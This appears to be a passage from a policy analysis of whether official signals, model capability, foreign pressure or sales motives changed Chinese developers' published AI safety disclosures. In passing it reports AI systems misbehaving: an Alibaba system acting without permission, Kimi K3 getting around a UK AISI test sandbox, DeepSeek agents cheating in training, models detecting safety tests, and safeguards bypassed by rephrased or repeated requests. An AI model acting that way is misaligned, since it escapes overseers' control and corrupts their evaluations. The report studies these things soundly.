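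This reasoning assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if Beijing had said nothing. New laws that affect only one group break that assumption. The Future of Life Institute writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety policies as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If those laws made Western companies disclose more, the formula would subtract too much and could hide a real effect in China.

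Averages also treat every step on the disclosure scale as equal. A developer can move from level 1 to level 2 by adding a sentence, but moving from 3 to 4 requires a decision about a release, so an average change of one level can mean very different things.

### What so few releases can show

If a developer has five releases, two of them after a signal, and no two have the same level, the later releases can take ten possible pairs of places in the ranking. If the signal made no difference, each pair is equally likely, and only one puts both later releases at the top. Chance alone would therefore produce that pattern one time in ten, which misses the threshold of one in twenty that researchers often use for significance. With six releases, three on each side of the signal, the chance of all three later releases ranking highest would be one in twenty, which just meets the threshold.

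Only one of Zhipu's five flagships came after Xi's July 2026 speech, and it would rank highest by chance one time in five. Moonshot also released only one of its six after the speech, so the equivalent chance is one in six. These chances cannot be multiplied to give one in thirty, because the companies did not act independently. They heard the same speech, competed with the same rivals and faced tests by the same foreign institutes, and Moonshot could see in August how Zhipu had handled GLM-5.3. Adding more Chinese developers to the sample would not solve this, because they would all be reacting to the same few events.

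The internet regulator's press conference, the state security minister's article and version 3.0 of the framework all came within two weeks in September 2026, and none of the four developers released a flagship during that time. Each signal therefore divides the releases into the same before and after groups, so the levels cannot show which signal mattered, however accurate they are.

The overlap can be much larger for a single company. At least six signals came between GLM-4 and GLM-4.5, from the Third Plenum to the Politburo session on AI. If GLM-4.5's documentation covers frontier risk in more detail than GLM-4's, all six signals would explain the change equally well.

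Other events can also overlap with signals. CAISI published its critical assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, the day Xi spoke in Shanghai, so no analysis of release dates can separate any effects of the two.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index assesses the same companies, and the people behind it have no stake in the disclosure scale. The institute collects documents and survey answers from AI companies, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The overall score is the average of the six, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table below uses the latest three of the index's four editions, from summer 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025), December 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and July 2026. None of the three covers Moonshot.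 The last column lists the risk assessment grades in the same order as the editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F, D+, F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F, D, F |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | –, D, F |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+, B, C+ |
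| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C, B, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C-, C+, C+ |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D, D, D+ |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F, D, D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | –, –, F |

These scores allow a difference-in-differences comparison. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 24 June 2025 for the summer edition and on 8 November 2025 for the next one, and TC260 published version 2.0 of its framework between those dates. Zhipu and DeepSeek gained 0.58 points on average between the two editions, while the five American companies gained 0.11. The difference of 0.47 points fits the hypothesis. By the July 2026 edition, however, the two Chinese companies had lost 0.40 points on average and the American companies 0.08. About two thirds of the relative gain had disappeared, even though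 Beijing had sent several more signals.

The December gain probably came more from changes in grading than from changes in the companies' documents. For that edition, the institute gave its reviewers a new explanation of how Chinese regulation shapes what companies do and disclose, and reviewers praised some practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The explanation affected only the Chinese companies' grades, so subtracting the change in American companies' grades does not remove its effect. Grading may also have become more generous overall, since no company's risk assessment grade fell between the two editions.

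Other changes make the overall scores harder to compare. In December the institute dropped two robustness tests, added a set of safety benchmarks and began to count three voluntary commitments. In July 2026 it added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use. The panel grew from six reviewers to eight and then shrank to seven. The six risk assessment indicators stayed essentially the same throughout, so that column is the most useful one here. It is also the closest to model documentation, while the overall grade includes matters such as whistleblower protection.

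In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu and xAI had both shared more about how they assess risk. xAI published Grok-4's results on biological and chemical knowledge, hacking and deception. The institute recorded that Zhipu had run its final safety tests on the released version of GLM-4.6, but found no details of those tests. Zhipu also answered the institute's survey and allowed outside evaluators to publish their findings without censorship. Its new openness therefore seems to have been mostly outside its model documents, where someone downloading GLM-4.6 would not have seen it.

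By July 2026 the institute was grading newer flagship models. It found no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and no details of any such tests for GLM-5, and it gave all three companies an F for risk assessment. Reviewers still had the explanation of Chinese regulation, so the lower grades cannot be due to its absence.

Alibaba was the one exception on loss of control. Reviewers credited it with being more open than its peers about misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developer's intentions. They mentioned an incident in which an Alibaba system had acted without permission, and one reviewer judged that the company had "properly addressed it". Yet the institute found no tests for scheming or misalignment in Qwen 3.5 Max's documents. DeepSeek's account of agents that cheat in training also appeared in a separate paper, so both companies have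 been more open about such behaviour outside their flagship documentation.

All these grades need some caution, because the institute wrote in summer 2025 that it scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. That could explain why Chinese grades are low, but not why they rose and fell. The July 2026 edition covers evidence only up to 3 June, so it excludes GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, the two releases with higher cyber levels.

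Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is less useful for comparing documentation before and after the signals, because its October 2023 and May 2024 editions both came before the first one. Stanford's later report on Alibaba covers only one of the four developers, and a single assessment cannot show whether that developer's documentation changed.

### Which companies have published safety frameworks

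A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities would make a company add safeguards, hold back a model or stop development. Under Meta's framework, for example, the company may release a model with moderate risk, does not release one with high risk, and stops developing one with critical risk. Outsiders can use such a document to check whether a company kept to its own rules.

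For its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. It found the same in July 2026, when it also found no framework from the French company Mistral. It has not assessed Moonshot.

The finding is most awkward for Zhipu, which had promised a framework in Seoul. In the summer of 2025 the institute urged it to keep that promise, but Zhipu still had not done so by June 2026, after 12 of the 16 signals in the table. When it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights two months later, it had no known published threshold against which to judge the decision.

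A framework can also be weak. xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, but did not link them to particular safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have weakened key commitments. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Western companies were thus publishing more detailed frameworks that promised less, and the disclosure scale would measure only the added detail.

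### Open developers outside China

The public cannot download Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models, which makes them poor comparisons for DeepSeek or Qwen. Other developers of open-weight models are a closer match because they face the same commercial pressures and also lose control of their weights after release.

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues compared the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a foundation model that year. They read the documents for each organisation's most popular model family, looking for five safeguards suited to open models: removing unsafe training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after deliberate tampering, releasing it in stages, and making copies traceable. Six of the ten families came from companies outside China (Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft and LG).

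Five of the six foreign companies reported removing unsafe data or something similar, but Alibaba was the only one of the three Chinese companies to do so. IBM gave the subject a whole section, while Alibaba and Google wrote no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, it retrained them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become, and described the results in a separate paper. No developer mentioned a staged release for safety or a way to trace copies.

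The foreign companies were therefore somewhat more open, but most of them also said little. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 the following year went beyond anything these nine companies had reported about staged release. Casper and colleagues warn that their comparison is not a scorecard, because a company may use a safeguard without mentioning it and because the researchers did not judge the quality of what companies wrote.

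A survey from one month shows the gap between the two groups, but a difference-in-differences comparison requires the change in each group over time. Meta's change is the clearest. For Llama 4, its 2025 open-weight model, Meta said it had tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological attacks but gave no details, which would score 2 on the disclosure scale. For its successor, Muse Spark, Meta published results in all three risk areas. It reported that the model without safeguards reached Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards had lowered the risk enough for release. This disclosure would score 4.

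On the same risk, DeepSeek fell by one level between R1 and V4, and Moonshot fell by two between K2 and K2.5. The average Chinese change between releases before and after version 2.0 of the framework is therefore −1.5. Meta's change is +2, so the estimated effect is −3.5. The size of this estimate means little, because it is based on three companies and Meta had changed its whole model line. Its direction is harder to dismiss, because the estimate would still be −1.5 if foreign developers had not changed at all, and would be positive only if they had fallen by more than 1.5 levels.

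Mistral is a closer match than Meta because it is a smaller company that still competes with open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3. But the institute had not assessed Mistral before, so there is no earlier result for comparison, and the finding does not establish what an ordinary foreign developer would have done.

Casper and colleagues counted downloads up to October 2025, and the institute's evidence ends in June 2026, so neither can show whether foreign open developers also began to publish more about cyberattacks in the second half of 2026. Until someone measures that, the increases at Zhipu and Moonshot are only before-and-after differences, with no foreign developers to compare against.

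## Which explanation fits the changes

The models' growing cyber capability explains the known increases in disclosure better than Beijing's public signals do. Zhipu and Moonshot wrote more about cyberattacks as their models became much better at carrying them out, but neither is known to have reported more about biological or chemical weapons or loss of control. The companies' wish to sell their models explains much of how they presented the results. Foreign pressure and private contact with Chinese officials may also have contributed.

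The two increases are exceptions in an industry that publishes very little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though it noted that companies could have tested them privately. The count includes many models that are not flagships and begins years before the first signal, so it cannot show whether the signals made a difference.

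### Five explanations and their predictions

Developers may have written more because they took Beijing's signals as a request, because their own models had become dangerous enough to need comment, or because they wanted to reassure foreign governments and customers. They may be telling Chinese authorities in private what they leave out of public documents. Or they may publish cyber results because the results help sell a model.

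| Explanation | Risks that should appear | Strong and weak models | Chinese and English documents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's signals | All that Beijing named, especially loss of control | Mostly alike | More in Chinese | Soon after a signal |
| Dangerous models | Cyberattack first | Warnings only for the strongest | Much the same | After a jump in capability |
| Foreign pressure | Those that foreign testers criticised | More for models sold or tested abroad | More in English | After a foreign test or a threat of limits |
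| Private reporting | None in public | No visible difference | No visible difference | No visible change |
| Sales | Cyberattack, with good scores | Any model that scores well | Wherever the customers are | At launch |

Private reporting can explain why developers would publish nothing about a risk, but not why they would publish more. The other explanations are all consistent with developers writing more about cyberattack, so distinguishing between them depends on what else changed, for which models, and when.

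### A response to Beijing

Chinese companies can see an advantage in following official hints even without a legal duty to do so. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the World AI Conference in July 2026, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that officials and academics used careful language on stage to signal policy guidance that companies "will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". Officials can also hold up a release. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI. Both known increases in disclosure came after Xi's speech at the 2026 conference.

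Some of Beijing's influence may not have been public. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report of 7 July, says officials met Chinese AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. According to Trivium China, the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Unlike Xi's speech, the talks bore directly on whether a developer could publish its weights. If Zhipu took part, the talks gave it a stronger reason to be careful with GLM-5.3 five weeks later. However, RANE also mentions a proposal to make stealing or leaking Chinese model technology an offence, so officials may have cared more about protecting the technology than about what attackers could do with it.

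The main problem for this explanation is that Beijing's most prominent warnings of 2026 concerned loss of control, while the restrictions Moonshot announced for K3.1 Pro in October concerned only cyberattack. Moonshot could also have discussed an incident with its own model. In August, according to The Standard, Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that UK AISI was using to test it. The internet regulator warned about the same kind of behaviour on 1 September. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

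The flagship reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot published soon after CAICT's coding tests did not discuss cyber danger. This weakens one possible defence of this explanation, which is that developers responded on cyberattack because Beijing had been most specific about it. Official advice also gave developers little guidance on what to test or publish. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but Carnegie Endowment found its proposed remedy unsatisfying. The framework asked only for better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models.

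### More dangerous models

Cyberattack capability is the danger most likely to appear first in a developer's own test results. The companies were already training their models to write and repair code, and those skills also help a model find and exploit flaws. A program can check whether an exploit works. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is harder, because someone with laboratory expertise has to judge whether its answers would be useful.

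The table compares scores for finding flaws (CyberGym) and building exploits (ExploitBench) with the number of signals before each release. K3's score comes from the British and American institutes, and the others come from developers' reports, so small differences mean little.

| Release | Date | CyberGym | ExploitBench | Earlier signals | Disclosure level for cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
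| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 17.3 | – | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 41.3 | – | 11 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 12 | 2 at most |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | 32 | 12 | Unscored |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 13 | 4 |

Beijing issued one more signal of concern between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, while the exploit score more than doubled. Zhipu also cited cyber ability as its reason for delaying the release of the weights. On 12 August, two days before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported a wider rise in risk, with its risk indices up severalfold and several models past a key threshold.

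Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 but immediately published those of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the same generation. This also fits the explanation that Zhipu based its decisions on capability. If it had just wanted to please Beijing, it would more probably have taken the same precaution with both models. The comparison is imperfect because TC260 itself recommends grading systems by risk, so a developer following its guidance might also treat the two models differently.

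Capability explains the differences between companies less well. K3 was stronger at cyber tasks than any earlier open-weight model, yet Moonshot gave only an engineering reason for publishing its weights later. Alibaba ranked Qwen3.8-Max second in the world and is not known to have delayed its weights on safety grounds. GLM-5.2 had led open-weight models in June, but Zhipu published no cyber results for it. Developers may have started to comment only when models became much better at exploits than K3, but two examples, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, are too few to establish such a threshold.

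### Capability as the cause of both

Improvements in Chinese models may also have changed what Beijing was saying. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, who linked the two, writes for DigiChina that decision makers had earlier treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate applications.

The pattern may go back further than 2026. Carnegie Endowment notes that China began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to another Carnegie study, R1 also gave China's leaders new confidence, in contrast to how China saw its position after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On this reading, officials worry about frontier risk when they believe Chinese companies could create it.

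An American model may have had a similar effect on all developers at once. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that Anthropic's Mythos, with its ability to find flaws and generate working exploits, helped put AI safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing in May 2026. Chinese developers read the same news and could have concluded that they needed to explain their models' cyber capabilities, whatever their own officials said.

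Suppose, as an invented example, that developers ignore Beijing and warn the public about 60 per cent of their highly capable models and 10 per cent of the rest. They release ten models before a speech, two of them highly capable, and ten after it, eight of them highly capable.

Expected warnings before = 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 2

Expected warnings after = 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 5

Warnings more than double after the speech, although the speech had no effect. Comparing equally capable models from before and after the speech would remove this false appearance of an effect. That comparison can't be made for GLM-5.3, because no earlier open-weight model came close to its exploit score.

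Attributing every change in the documents to capability can hide Beijing's influence. If better models alarmed officials, who then pressed developers to be careful, capability would have changed the documents partly through Beijing. The meetings of July 2026 could have worked this way. Comparing the documents for equally capable models from before and after the meetings would still reveal Beijing's part.

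In releases where capability and official signals changed separately, the limited evidence leans towards capability as the explanation. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 came out after official warnings but had modest cyber scores, and neither report discussed the danger. K3 fits this explanation less well, because its cyber capability jumped but its launch post gave no safety reason for releasing the weights later. It came out a day before Xi's speech, so it could be evidence that capability was not enough without a signal.

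### Foreign tests, buyers and possible limits

Chinese models alarmed foreign officials well before Zhipu and Moonshot changed their documentation. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, GLM-5.2 attracted wide attention in June 2026, days before leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. AKE's *China* (2026) reports that K3 then reopened a debate in Washington about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips.

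Developers had foreign business to protect. Zhipu, for instance, sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A record of careful releases could help such a company keep its customers and argue against new limits.

The timing makes foreign criticism a plausible explanation. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI criticised GLM-5.2, and Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro three months after the British and American institutes assessed K3. Moonshot also aims not to extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability with open weights, which addresses the main foreign complaint that open release gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

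GLM-5.3 fits this explanation less well. A company trying mainly to calm Washington would be unlikely to advertise that its model's cyber skill had grown faster than expected. Zhipu also said nothing in the model card about its safeguards or about the biology questions that GLM-5.2 had answered readily.

DeepSeek also received foreign criticism, but it made no known changes to its own documents. In July 2026, AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reported a UK AISI finding that users could get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by asking again. In its next launch post, for V4.1-Flash in September, DeepSeek promoted performance and price. The "systemic risk" assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI is better evidence of foreign influence, but it is not DeepSeek's own document.

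Comparing Chinese and English documents could help show whether developers meant the changes for foreign or domestic readers. Both Chinese and American news outlets reported that Zhipu had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cyber capabilities, but one release is too little to settle the question. Most of the disclosure levels are based on technical reports in English, so Chinese launch posts for other models could contain more disclosures.

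### Reporting in private

China's system gives developers several ways to inform the authorities without informing the public. The Standard describes it as a combination of developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who works on AI governance, says the system does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. It depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

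TC260 added guidelines on emergencies in September 2025. AI Safety in China reports that they classify and grade AI incidents and set up channels for handling them. The guidelines do not explicitly cover frontier risk, although their examples of harmful content include an AI system that shares hacking techniques.

CAICT's tests give outsiders their best view of what the state knows and the public does not. In July 2025 CAICT released its evaluation of fifteen open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. Testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. They checked for ordinary faults, such as invented facts and broken programs, and whether the models would help with malware.

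| Risk grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The models performed poorly on misuse tests, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. When testers described what they wanted in plain language, 9.5 per cent of outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks and resisted malicious rewriting of existing code only 53.7 per cent of the time.

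CAICT anonymised most of the results, so the public cannot tell which two models it rated high risk. However, eleven of the fifteen models received a medium or high rating, and only six of the fifteen came from Zhipu or DeepSeek, so at least five Qwen models must have been rated medium or high. No similar conclusion follows for Zhipu or DeepSeek, because the four models with lower risk ratings could include all of either company's models.

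Other results in CAICT's report are just as hard to trace. It states that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at three times the rate when testers tried to induce it. One case where CAICT did name the model concerned content security. Working with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

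CAICT's results do not prove that Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek reported anything privately to the authorities, because CAICT could download the open models and test them without the developers' help. CAICT also acknowledges that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more weight on frontier risk. In July 2026 the authorities began building another safety benchmark, aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). Private files may therefore contain much more about content than about weapons.

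CAICT invited companies to register their models for its first tests of 2026. It planned to run the evaluations in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme covers the safety of coding models, AI on smartphones, agents that automate security work, and how independently AI can write code. No results from this round are known for the four developers. Companies choose whether to register, so one that expects a bad grade can stay away. Customers also learn little from a certificate unless the score comes with it.

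Developers publish some safety material separately from their model reports. In spring 2025, around the time of the Politburo's session on AI, Alibaba published a report on its alignment measures, red teaming and content screening tools, according to AI Safety in China. Someone who read only Qwen's flagship reports would have missed it.

Zhipu is the most convincing case of private testing. It said it had spent two weeks evaluating GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but it published no findings. Other developers' silence could equally mean that they ran no tests. Only a later disclosure, such as named results from CAICT, could show which is true.

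### Export controls and draft laws

The export controls proposed on 16 October 2026 would add another private channel, but no general duty to test a model for dangers or to publish the results. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times.

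A developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights or other core technology if the model used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best on measures such as performance and usage. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have more than two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

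The draft also covers cyber skills. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a proposed ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that find software flaws would need a licence if they met specified benchmarks.

While the ministries consider the draft, exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies. According to ChinaTalk, they must state the recipient, the technology code, the end user and end use, and a secrecy grade on the registration form. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which could include publishing weights. Moonshot may therefore have had to register its release of the K3.1 Pro weights in early November. However, these questions concern the transfer, not the model's safety.

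The draft could still encourage testing indirectly, because a company has to know how its model performs to know whether the rules apply. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the proposed ban takes into account a system's success in generating malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. The last two are also warning signs for loss of control. A company whose model is near those limits would have a reason to measure these abilities and discuss the results with officials.

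The controls are unlikely to end open release. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the Commerce Ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source exports. China has no established procedure for issuing automatic licences for technology exports, but Colville notes that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. He thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases, though they could later use the same system to delay or block them.

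Draft AI laws would go further. One expert draft, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would require developers and providers to "assess and explain the safety risks" of their products, though the clause does not state who must receive the explanation. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed special duties for foundation models and licences for high-risk activities, while a group at the China University of Political Science and Law favours closer governance of advanced systems. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that neither proposal has legal effect. A third group, at Nanjing University, released a short statement of principles in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

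One of the drafters, Zhou Hui, also wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the power to suspend dangerous AI development. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. AI Safety in China reports that Zhang Linghan, who led another draft, expects lawmakers to add AI provisions to existing laws. None of these proposals required developers to publish anything with the models released up to October 2026.

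### Cyber skill as a selling point

Chinese developers have a market for cyber skills. The Standard reports that they promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect, modify and run them for defence. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* quotes an expert who saw K3 as an attempt to escape the stereotype of Chinese models as a cheap alternative. Attention also helps start-ups attract investment and talent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models*.

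Commercial incentives explain why the documents contain cyber scores and no biology results. Security companies will pay for a model that finds software flaws, but a high score on questions about nerve agents would only frighten customers. Habit may also contribute. Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, says Chinese laboratories have focused mainly on capability benchmarks, while Western ones such as Anthropic have invested heavily in alignment research (The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A developer with that habit already has cyber scores to publish, but may have no comparable results on loss of control.

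Sales motives explain the GLM-5.3 model card well, but not the warnings in Zhipu's launch announcements. Moonshot had even less commercial reason to report that its restrictions had lowered K3.1 Pro's score on a cyber test, unless it hoped to attract buyers who value caution. Sales motives also explain K3's model card poorly, because Moonshot left out CyberGym even though the British and American institutes found K3 the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Of the 31 safety results SemiAnalysis counted, 22 were not available by launch, when publicity is most useful.

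The export controls could soon make cyber scores less attractive as advertising. A developer that publishes a very high score for finding software flaws would give the Commerce Ministry evidence that its technology needs a licence. Beijing presented the controls as a safety measure, but if they take effect and lead developers to drop such scores from launch posts while models keep improving, the public will know less about the danger.
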